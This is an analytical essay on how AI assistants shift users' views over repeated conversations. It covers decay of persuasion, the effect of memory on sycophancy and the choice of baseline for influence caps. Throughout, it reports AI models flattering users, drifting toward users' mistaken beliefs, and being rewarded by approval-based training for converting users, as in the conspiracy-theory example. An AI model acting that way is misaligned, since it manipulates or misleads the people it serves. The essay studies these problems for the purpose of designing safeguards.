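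Other studies have found slower fading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models, champion debaters, professional canvassers and ordinary people changed views on British policy issues. Of the people whom the AI or the humans had tried to persuade, 2,782 rated the issues again, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, so about 14% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. This follow-up was not preregistered either.

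If the AI's effect shrank by a steady 16% a week, less than a thousandth of it would remain after ten months. The subjects and conversations differed, but the two results suggest that influence fades quickly at first and then more slowly, leaving a small part that can last for most of a year. The conspiracy-belief trials also suggest that some influence lasts, since their effect was still there after two months.

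Changes in moral judgments may be even more durable, though the evidence is thin. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Forty-seven participants returned about two weeks later.

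| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The paper's abstract describes the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks, but neither of the later changes was statistically significant. The chatbot also pushed every rating towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also point to stable ratings of the acts that people had not discussed in moral terms, but those ratings started near the middle and had little room to drift towards it. The safest reading is that a brief conversation can still affect a moral judgment two weeks later, but the size of the effect is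 uncertain.

### Adding the sessions up

A simple model shows how repeated conversations would combine. Suppose each session moves the user by *d*, and a share *r* of any earlier shift survives until the next session. After the first session, the total is *d*. By the second, only *rd* of that is left, and the new session adds another *d*. After *n* sessions, the total is

*d* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) = *d* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

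If *r* is less than 1, *rⁿ* shrinks towards zero as the sessions continue, so the total approaches *d*/(1 − *r*). It levels off there because the amount that fades between sessions grows until it matches the amount each session adds.

The side experiment on social media gives both numbers. Its effect fell from 0.168 SD to 0.101 in three weeks, so *r*³ is about 0.60 and weekly retention, *r*, is about 0.84. If the same week of persuasion were repeated indefinitely, the total would approach 0.168/0.156, or about 1.1 SD, which is three times the effect of the open conversation about basic income. The last column below converts the totals to Maya's scale, with one SD again equal to 25 points.

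| Weeks of repetition | Total shift (SD) | Points on Maya's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 11 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 20 |
| 26 | 1.06 | 27 |
| No end | 1.08 | 27 |

On these assumptions, an assistant that argued one side every week would pass a 10-point cap in the third week. Most of the build-up would happen in the first two months.

Very small pushes look much less worrying under the same arithmetic. If shifts in Maya's views faded at the same rate over her six months of sessions, about 86% of a shift would survive from one session to the next, and pushes of 0.4 points would level off at about 3 points instead of reaching 12. Each session would have to move her by about 1.7 points for the total to reach 12. A tracker that added up the effects of her sessions and ignored fading would report that the assistant's influence on her was over the cap when it was actually less than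 a third of the cap.

The 1.1 SD figure is very uncertain because a small change in *r* makes a large difference to the total. The total would approach 0.6 SD if the true effect after three weeks was one standard error lower than measured, and 3.0 SD if it was one standard error higher.

The 1.1 SD figure is better treated as an upper bound than as a forecast, because the model assumes that the twentieth conversation moves someone as much as the first. Later conversations probably move people less, because the assistant runs out of new arguments, the people who were easiest to persuade have already moved, and nobody can go past the end of the scale. Applied to the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, the model produces an impossible total. If 14% of an effect survives for ten months and the effect decays at a steady rate, about 96% survives from one week to the next, so weekly conversations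 worth 12.9 points each would eventually move people by about 290 points on a 100-point scale.

There are signs of diminishing returns even within one conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human debater, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell from about 14 points to 10. So three times as many claims produced only about 1.4 times the effect.

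Saturation is easy to add to the model. Suppose nobody can move by more than *M* in total, and each session adds less as the user gets closer to that limit, so that a session adds *d* × (1 − total/*M*). The total then levels off at

*d* / (1 − *r* + *d*/*M*)

If *M* is 1 SD, which is only a guess, the influence from weekly repetition approaches about 0.52 SD, or 13 points on Maya's scale. That is half the original figure but still more than her cap.

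The other reason to treat the figure as an upper bound is that most subjects don't come up every week. If a persuasive conversation happens in only a share *p* of weeks, the average total falls to roughly *p* times the original. In the covert group, *p* was about 0.16, so the model would predict a shift of about 0.13 SD after eight weeks, nearly four times what Velez and colleagues measured. The remaining gap is unsurprising, since they had paid people to discuss social media, whereas the covert assistant could mention basic income only in passing.

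The bound would be too low, however, if later conversations influenced people more than earlier ones, which could happen if users came to trust the assistant more. The studies of repeated personal conversations are therefore important.

### Repeated advice and growing reliance

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has run some of the largest experiments on influence. Gausen's talk about that work, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, described influence as accumulating over time and said it can grow with repeated exposure. The month-long trial she presented mainly concerned people's attachment to AI, so it doesn't establish that their opinions on other subjects keep shifting.

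That trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking or claiming to have feelings. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and took a final survey a month later.

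After the month of conversations, people who had talked to the warmer versions believed more strongly that AI is conscious than those who had talked to the colder ones, by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who had only one conversation and were surveyed a month later, the difference was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. The belief may need repetition to form, or a single conversation could have caused a shift that faded before the survey. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to the two trials.

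Over the month-long trial, some effects grew with repeated use, some shrank and some levelled off early. People's sadness at ending the conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week, mostly because of a jump in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Their sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. The warmer versions moved people 14 points towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool, but that difference was there after the first week and then stayed about the same.

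*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of someone who repeatedly asks for personal advice. In the study, 992 people talked to an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days about relationship topics such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained friendship. With each session, participants rated the model as more competent and more useful, felt closer to it and became more willing to follow its advice, whether or not it remembered their earlier conversations. The rise in willingness was small, at 0.08 per session on the researchers' standardised measure, compared with 0.19 for closeness. After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the AI for advice than friends, acquaintances or experts.

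The study had no group that went without AI, so some of these changes could have come from getting used to the task. It also measured willingness to take advice, not whether the advice changed anyone's view of their partner or friend. Still, if people become more willing to act on an assistant's advice, *d* may rise over the first few sessions before saturation lowers it.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found a similar shift over a longer period. Working with OpenAI, they asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned the kind of topic each person would discuss. Before and after the 28 days, they asked participants whether they would choose AI to talk about personal issues. The analysis covers 981 people.

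| Assigned subject | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Preferences barely moved in the non-personal group, so the change in the other two probably came from what people discussed and not simply from a month of using ChatGPT. The share of all participants who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Shi and colleagues asked people whom they would choose but didn't check whom they actually turned to afterwards. They surveyed people only at the start and end, so the shift could have built up over four weeks or happened in the first few days. Their shorter experiments make an early shift plausible. After one five-minute conversation about an emotional experience, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who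 had talked to a human stranger.

A dataset from Italy could help separate quick shifts from slow ones. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 adults discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with an AI model in four weekly sessions of ten turns each. Each person kept the same subject and model throughout, and after every session rated how far the conversation had changed their opinion. The data are public, so researchers can check whether the fourth session changed people less than the first. But people are poor at noticing how much their own beliefs have changed, as the spanking experiment showed, and the study had no comparison group without AI. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, and those who found the conversations pointless were probably more likely to drop out.

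None of these experiments randomly assigned people to have one, four or ten persuasive conversations about the same opinion and then measured that opinion months later. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects they found. Until then, accumulation is plausible for a subject the user keeps raising and unlikely to matter much for one the assistant mentions in passing. The longer studies give clearer evidence that users become more willing to confide in an assistant and take its advice. A tracker that followed Maya's views topic by topic would miss that change, even though that willingness could make every later conversation more persuasive.

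## Whether memory changes users' views or confirms them

Persistent memory could make an assistant more persuasive, because it could use what it knows about a user's worries to choose its arguments. Memory could also make the assistant agree with the user more. So far, researchers have mostly found this second effect, but they have seldom checked what happens to the user's own views.

### ChatGPT before the midterms

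The best evidence from a real product is the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by Princeton researchers. In the four days before the November 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked political questions through their own accounts. It asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The participants told the researchers which party they favoured, but ChatGPT could only have inferred this from their earlier chats.

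Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing which answers had used memory. Because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, the researchers also measured how much its slant varied without memory. The difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 SD larger than the difference between two answers without memory. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD towards the participant's own party, less than a tenth of a point on the −3 to +3 scale.

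This slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but if memory made no difference, that would still happen by chance a quarter of the time.

The researchers call their analysis preliminary and say the numbers may change. The audit may understate the effect of memory. Political scientists wrote the questions, so the wording didn't hint at a user's politics as the user's own questions might. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often see a user's full name and approximate location, so those answers may already have been slightly personalised.

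### Agreement after two weeks of real use

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State (2025) studied personal advice, where memory had a much larger effect. They had 38 American students spend two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they would normally ask an AI, and the students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's whole conversation history or a short memory profile drawn from it, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts.

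The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in all ten cases the forum had decided that the poster had. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
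| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the five models, the condensed profile raised agreement far more than the conversations it came from did. This is worrying because commercial assistants also condense what they know about a user. But the researchers paired the profile with an instruction to personalise the answer, and they suspect that the instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Some of the full history's effect also had nothing to do with the student, since Llama 4 Scout's agreement still rose by 15 points when the researchers gave it unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length.

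Jain and colleagues tested political answers separately. Two models each explained possible government policies on subjects such as taxes and immigration, with and without the student's conversation history, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. History alone made no significant difference. But when a model inferred a student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views, on a four-point scale, than when it could not infer them at all. They didn't test memory profiles on these questions.

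A model can use a profile without agreeing more, as GPT 5.1 did. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, MIT's account of the study, Zewe quotes Jain as saying that the boundary between personalisation and sycophancy "is not a fine line". For example, an assistant can remember that Maya rents her flat and still tell her that she has misread the budget.

### Benchmarks built to find failures

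PersistBench, by Pulipaka and colleagues, tests how models misuse memory. It has 200 cases in which a model should give an objective answer but has a stored memory of what the user believes or how they see themselves. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was about 97%. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of the cases.

Those rates don't mean that assistants flatter their users 97% of the time. The researchers used a search procedure that kept the cases most likely to make models fail, then checked them on other models. They also asked each question three times and counted a case as failed if any of the three answers was sycophantic. If each answer fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in three is

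1 − (1 − *p*)³

A failure rate of 59% then requires a *p* of only about 26%, and a rate of 97% requires about 69%. Those values are still high, and turning memory off substantially reduced the failures, so memory seems to cause many of them. But the benchmark is better for comparing models than for estimating how often Maya's assistant would defer to her. It also covers models that developers have since replaced.

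In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) investigated why memory has this effect. They generated conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief, passed them through three commercial memory systems, and then asked models a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's mistake. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation, but 41.2% when it had only the notes from Mem0, one of the memory systems. On science and medicine, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

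The notes often recorded what the user had claimed and left out the correction. Suppose Maya says the ballot measure will close the library, and her assistant shows her that it won't. A system like Mem0 might store only that Maya is worried about the library closing, and the next session would start from her mistake. With Mem0, whether the assistant had earlier supported or challenged the user's mistake made almost no difference on moral questions. But if the user had accepted the correction, the failure rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

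Memory also moved the model's answers towards the user when the user was right. In the moral cases where the user had been right and the model would have been wrong, the stored notes led the model to the correct answer 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the memory system.

### Whether users' views follow

None of these studies shows that memory entrenches anyone's views. The Princeton researchers didn't report whether the slanted answers affected participants' views, Jain and colleagues say they didn't study effects on beliefs, and the two benchmarks involved no users. The audit's 0.10 SD also can't be converted into points on Maya's scale, because the standard deviation is for slant across answers, not opinion across people.

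In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues measured both sides of the conversation. They had people debate a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which started by arguing against their view. For some participants, the model also had a profile of their background, general opinions and reasons for their view. A comparison group read an argument instead.

| Movement beyond the comparison group (five-point scale) | Standard chatbot | Chatbot with a profile |
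|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Chatbot | 1.20 | 1.46 |

Neither figure for the participants was distinguishable from zero. The chatbot's position shifted substantially, mostly towards that of the person it was supposed to argue against, and it shifted further when the chatbot had the profile. One short debate is weak evidence about months of use, but the result fits the idea that an assistant that knows its user yields to them more than it persuades them.

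Even an assistant that favours the user's view doesn't necessarily entrench it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. It gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the AI made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the AI to drive people's choices further apart.

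Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn something from the arguments and discount the flattery, at least when they are used to it. Memory might make flattery harder to discount, because Maya can't allow for a slant she doesn't notice. Participants in the study by Jiang and colleagues rated the chatbot with a profile as no more sycophantic than the standard one, although it had moved further. That memory has this effect is still a guess, since nobody appears to have tested whether people discount flattery less when it draws on memory.

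*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a chatbot can keep people from changing a mistaken view. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Those who used an ordinary chatbot did as badly as those whose chatbot was told to supply only examples that confirmed their guess. Both groups were less likely to find the rule than people who saw random examples that fitted it, and they became too confident in their wrong guesses. The random examples helped because some of them contradicted what people expected. A number puzzle is very different from a political question, but the same mechanism could apply to any view that someone never has to test.

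### What a cap would miss

The simplest cap would limit how far a user's view moves from where it started. A developer might well prefer it because it doesn't require estimating how much the view would have changed without the assistant. But it can't detect when an assistant entrenches a view the user already holds, which is a serious flaw given the evidence that memory makes assistants more agreeable.

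Suppose Maya starts at 40 and, without an assistant, public meetings and talks with her neighbours would have moved her to 55 by September. The table shows what three different assistants might do.

| What the assistant does | Maya in September | Distance from her starting view | Cumulative influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps agreeing with her doubts | 40 | 0 | −15 |
| Never discusses the measure | 55 | 15 | 0 |
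| Answers her doubts with good evidence | 60 | 20 | +5 |

Under a 10-point cap on distance, only the assistant that kept her at 40 would comply, although it influenced her most. The assistant that never discussed the measure would exceed the cap without having influenced her. If the rule also required that assistant to reverse the excess, it would have to argue her back down to 50, which would change its influence from zero to minus 5.

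A cap on how far an assistant can move a user's views would also penalise disagreement. An assistant that agrees with everything Maya says will seldom change her views much, whereas one that questions her might. Training assistants to stay under the cap would therefore reward agreement, which users may already favour to some extent. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted a chatbot that opposed their view less than one that reinforced it, with average ratings of 4.56 and 5.17. A balanced chatbot averaged 5.49, so users don't seem to insist on agreement, but the cap would give developers another reason to avoid chatbots that disagree with users.

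Under a cap on cumulative influence in both directions, the 15 points of entrenchment would be a breach. To detect it, the tracker would need evidence that Maya would otherwise have reached 55, and her record contains none because her answers in March and September are the same.

### Counting more than the change in view

A tracker could look for other signs of entrenchment. The easiest to add is confidence, since the assistant could ask Maya how sure she is as well as what she thinks. A view can stay at 40 and become much harder to change. Suppose that a new study of the measure would justify a view of 70 by itself, and that Maya's new view is a weighted average:

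new view = (*w* × 40 + 70) / (*w* + 1)

Here *w* is the weight she gives her existing view relative to the study. If *w* is 1, the study moves her from 40 to 55. If months of agreement from the assistant have raised *w* to 3, it moves her only to 47.5. In that case the assistant halved the study's effect on her before it was published, even though her stated view stayed at 40 during those months.

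More confidence isn't always a bad sign, though. Participants who talked to the AI in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment became surer of their decisions, but they also did better on questions with a correct answer. If Maya has read the budget and heard the best objections, some extra confidence is justified, so the tracker would need information about what she had heard.

An assistant could check whether it tends to confirm users' views by counting how many of its points support each user's existing view. Suppose 62% do, which is roughly the share in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. On a proposed measure, 62% of the points supporters hear would then be in favour, compared with 38% of those opponents hear. If there were equal numbers of each, a reviewer who pooled all their conversations would find that 50% of the points favoured the measure and conclude that the assistant was balanced.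 The Princeton researchers could detect the slant towards each user's side because they had asked people which party they favoured.

Counting reasons is still a poor way to measure influence. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a count would have flagged an assistant that was bringing people's choices closer together. A low share of opposing points is a good reason for the assistant to offer Maya more of them, but it doesn't prove that the assistant has entrenched her view. If she grows more confident while hearing fewer and fewer objections, that would be a stronger warning than either sign alone.

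Changes in view that an assistant prevents are the hardest to count, because one person's record doesn't show them. Researchers can detect them by comparing groups, as Batista and Griffiths did, but opposite effects cancel out in an average. Suppose half of a town would have moved up by 15 points and the other half down by 15. An assistant that kept everyone where they started would leave the town's average the same and change only the spread of views.

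## Which baseline to measure influence against

Cumulative influence is the difference between Maya's views and the views she would have held without the assistant. A developer could instead measure from what she thought in March, or ask her in September whether she is happy with the change. The same 12 points can be acceptable by one of these measures and unacceptable by another.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of judging an AI system whose users change. It finds that each one either leads the system to influence people in ways they may not want or makes it too cautious to be much use.

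### Users whose judgments change

Standard training methods assume a single reward function, a fixed rule that scores every action. In Carroll and colleagues' framework, the score also depends on the user's state of mind, *θ*, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the user judges an action. The same action can therefore score well in one state of mind and badly in another, and the system's actions influence the user's next state of mind.

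A policy, *π*, is a rule for choosing actions. Let *π*₀ be the policy of always doing nothing, and let *ξ* be the user's path through states of mind, *θ*₀, *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and so on. The system influences the user if

P(*ξ* | *π*) ≠ P(*ξ* | *π*₀)

An assistant influences a user if it makes some paths more or less likely than they would have been if it had done nothing. The right-hand side is natural drift. If Maya would have moved from 40 to 55 on her own and her assistant keeps her at 40, the two sides differ, so the definition counts entrenchment as influence. It doesn't measure how large the influence is or whether it is good.

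In the main example, Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories makes him a believer at the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state.

| Bob's state of mind | Score for leaving him alone | Score for showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises Bob's approval as he gives it at each moment. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step, while he still hates them, and 100 at every later step. Over *H* steps the total is 100*H* − 200, compared with 10*H* for leaving him alone.

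| Steps | Always leaves him alone | Always shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over any horizon longer than two steps, the system does best by converting Bob. His natural self would object to the conversion, even for the times when he would be a believer.

### Why training on approval can reward influence

The system in this example can change the user without intending to, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned high scores, and one way to earn them is to change the person who gives them. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return from the second to the first. If the long-run average score is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that maximises moment-to-moment approval over a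 long enough horizon will cause the change.

Shortening the horizon over which a system optimises does not reliably prevent harmful influence. A clickbait headline gets a click immediately but loses the user's trust later, and a system that optimises only for the next step ignores that loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also lets a system learn slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addiction. A system that appears to use a short horizon may also, in effect, use a long one. If a company chooses each video to maximise predicted watch time for the whole session and keeps retraining on the results, the system can end up behaving much like one trained to optimise over a long horizon.

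Chatbots fit the framework less well than recommender systems. During training, people usually rate a chatbot's answers after reading them, so an answer can earn a high rating by changing the rater's judgment. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain sycophancy. They admit that the comparison depends on simplifying assumptions, and the rater is often not the person the chatbot will later talk to.

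The incentive also makes users' approval poor evidence that an assistant benefits them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that when a system can change what people want, their use of it is no longer independent evidence that it is good for them. Consistent with this, users gave high ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs from Claude.

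### Eight answers to whose judgment counts

Because users change, a developer has to decide which version of the user should score the assistant's behaviour. Carroll and colleagues compared eight options.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | The system converts him | Rewards making users easier to please |
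| Final reward | The user at the end | The system converts him | Permits any influence that the user ends up liking |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | He stays as he started | Locks people in |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have been without the system | The system leaves him alone | Gives up on improving on natural drift |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The system leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
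| Myopic reward | The user now, one step at a time | He stays as he started | Limits the system and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | The system leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

If influence is judged by the user's initial views, the system gains nothing by changing those views. But a therapy chatbot that served a man's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. If Bob starts as a believer, a system judged this way keeps him one, and if he recovers by chance, it converts him again. This standard can even justify pushing someone away from his initial views. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man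 longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

Final views have the opposite fault, because anyone whom an assistant has successfully persuaded, honestly or not, will tend to approve of the result.

Natural drift avoids both problems. It lets Maya change, and the assistant can't alter the standard by changing her. But under this baseline, whatever would have happened anyway counts as right, including the effect of a false leaflet about the library. Kanwal and Tran, who proposed bounded influence, accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path reflects addiction, discrimination or violence. For example, a man who is drifting into a gambling habit may need an assistant to interfere.

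The last option, ParetoUD, allows only changes that every version of the user would accept. This works well in Carroll and colleagues' example of someone stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either one to staying stuck, so the system may encourage either. But Bob's natural self objects to every conspiracy theory, so the rule blocks them all. Kanwal and Tran point out that doing nothing always passes this test, and they expect the rule to result in inaction in many real situations.

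A better formula may not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone when her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge beforehand, but once she has energy she wants the trainer to nudge her every time. Many people would protect Bob and nudge Diana, but a rule based only on the scores must treat them the same way. An AI using real-time reward would influence both of them, while one using natural drift or ParetoUD would influence neither.

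### When forbidding influence means doing nothing

A developer could try to avoid the question by forbidding influence, as the constrained objective in the table does by requiring P(*ξ* | *π*) to equal P(*ξ* | *π*₀) exactly. Bob would certainly have stayed in his natural state if the system had done nothing, so a single conspiracy theory breaks the rule. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, this objective recommended only inaction.

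An ordinary assistant would do even worse, because states of mind include beliefs. Telling Maya when the polling station closes changes what she believes, so it counts as influence. Carroll and colleagues think a change in belief alone probably shouldn't count as a change in preferences, but they doubt that anyone can reliably separate the two.

The distinction affects how to count Maya's 12 points. She may have wanted cheaper housing all along and learned from the budget summary that the measure would pay for it. Kanwal and Tran model beliefs separately and divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants to lasting values. The 12 points might not count at all toward a limit on changes to her values, but they would all count toward a limit on changes to her support for the measure.

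### What counts as doing nothing

An assistant that does nothing can be written as *π*₀, but it is unclear what that means in practice. It could mean that Maya has no assistant, or a different one. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the choice of baseline can matter when she ends up at 58.

| What the assistant is compared with | Maya's support in that case | Cumulative influence |
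|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 46 | 12 |
| The same assistant without memory | 53 | 5 |
| A rival assistant | 56 | 2 |
| An hour with the official voter guide | 61 | −3 |

Only the first comparison puts the assistant over a 10-point cap, so a company that could choose its own baseline would have a reason to prefer one of the others.

Researchers who study social media have also had difficulty choosing a baseline. They have measured a ranking algorithm's effect on people by comparing it with a chronological feed, other algorithms, random recommendations and no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues note that the right choice is still disputed. Kanwal and Tran think it depends on the setting, and suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for educational software.

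For a cap on one person's shift, having no assistant seems the right baseline, because the worry is what the assistant has done to that person, whether or not a competitor would have done the same. But "no assistant" could mean removing only that person's assistant or removing everyone's. If Maya's neighbours get their arguments from the same assistant and repeat them to her, the effect of those arguments counts as natural drift under the first reading and as influence under the second.

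### A cap as a relaxed constraint

An influence cap is a milder version of the rule that forbids influence. The assistant maximises its usual score, but only among policies that satisfy

*D*(P(*ξ* | *π*), P(*ξ* | *π*₀)) ≤ *ε*

Here *D* measures how far the user's likely paths diverge from natural drift, and *ε* is the most divergence the developer will tolerate. Setting *ε* to zero forbids all influence, while a very large *ε* makes the cap ineffective. Values in between let an assistant be useful while limiting how much it can change people, which is the main attraction of a cap.

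The amount of influence *ε* allows depends on *D*. One standard choice is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of paths. With *ε* at 0.1, the system can convert Bob with a probability of up to 10%. Using the full 10% raises its expected score over ten steps from 100 to 170 (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 800). Every increase in *ε* raises the score further, so the system uses its whole allowance. With a million users like Bob, it would convert about 100,000 and leave the rest alone. A cap in points, like Maya's, would instead limit how far each person moves. Both caps limit how far the system can act on its incentive to influence people, but neither removes that incentive.

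Kanwal and Tran use a different measure. At each step they take the gap between the user's expected preferences under the assistant and under the baseline, and they limit the sum of these gaps over all steps to a budget, *B*. This makes the timing of influence important. If Maya's shift of 12 points lasts once it has happened, it adds 12 points to the sum at every step from then on, so an earlier shift uses more of the budget.

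| When the assistant moves Maya 12 points | Budget used over 30 sessions |
|---|---|
| All in session 1 | 360 |
| Evenly, 0.4 points per session | 186 |
| All in session 30 | 12 |

A budget of 100 would forbid the first two patterns but allow a sudden push just before the vote. Kanwal and Tran add a limit on the size of the gap at each step. They describe it as a limit on speed, but their formula doesn't restrict how fast the gap grows. It works much like the 10-point cap and would forbid all three patterns. Both limits use averages, so an assistant equally likely to push Maya up or down by 12 points would have an average gap of zero and satisfy both.

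No calculation can determine the right *ε*. Kanwal and Tran leave the budget and the baseline open, as choices that depend partly on values. A single *ε* would also treat Bob and Diana alike, because their paths diverge from natural drift by the same amount. An accuracy rule, such as Kanwal and Tran's requirement that the assistant not increase a user's factual errors, would help only partly. The assistant must satisfy all their conditions at once, so a limit on influence could still stop it partway through correcting what Maya read in the leaflet about the library.

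### Whose endorsement counts, and when

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks. If he does ask years later, she has to decide whether to follow his earlier wishes or his current ones. Maya's assistant would be in a similar position if Maya set a limit in March and wanted to remove it in September.

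In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that the ordinary rules of rational choice fail for decisions such as becoming a parent, because people can't know beforehand what the experience will be like and it may change what they care about. She and Cass Sunstein later applied this argument to a popular test for nudges, which is whether people judge themselves better off afterward.

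*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) illustrates the objection with someone who prefers to remain childless. The government nudges them into adopting, they come to love the child, and they are glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, even though it steered them towards something they didn't want and then changed their values so that they approved of it. Asking Maya at session 30 whether she minds her 12 points has the same flaw.

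One fix is to require the user's approval both before and after the change, and ParetoUD extends this idea to every state of mind the user could reach. Pettigrew thinks the simple fix still fails, partly because it ignores how strongly the earlier and later selves hold their preferences. A man might badly want help getting over his distrust of therapy and later wish, very mildly, that nobody had pushed him. Under this rule, his later self could veto the help.

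Pettigrew's own approach is to weigh the values that a person holds at different times against each other. Applied to Bob, it shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose his natural self's scores get a weight of *w*, and his believing self's get 1 − *w*. At each step, showing him conspiracy theories is 110 points worse than leaving him alone by his natural self's scores, and 200 points better by his believing self's. The weighted total favours showing them if

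200 × (1 − *w*) > 110 × *w*

which is true whenever *w* is below about 0.65. Equal weights would therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The sum also assumes that a point means the same to both versions of him, which Carroll and colleagues regard as doubtful. It seems reasonable to give less weight to a self that the assistant created by bad means, but then the means are doing most of the work.

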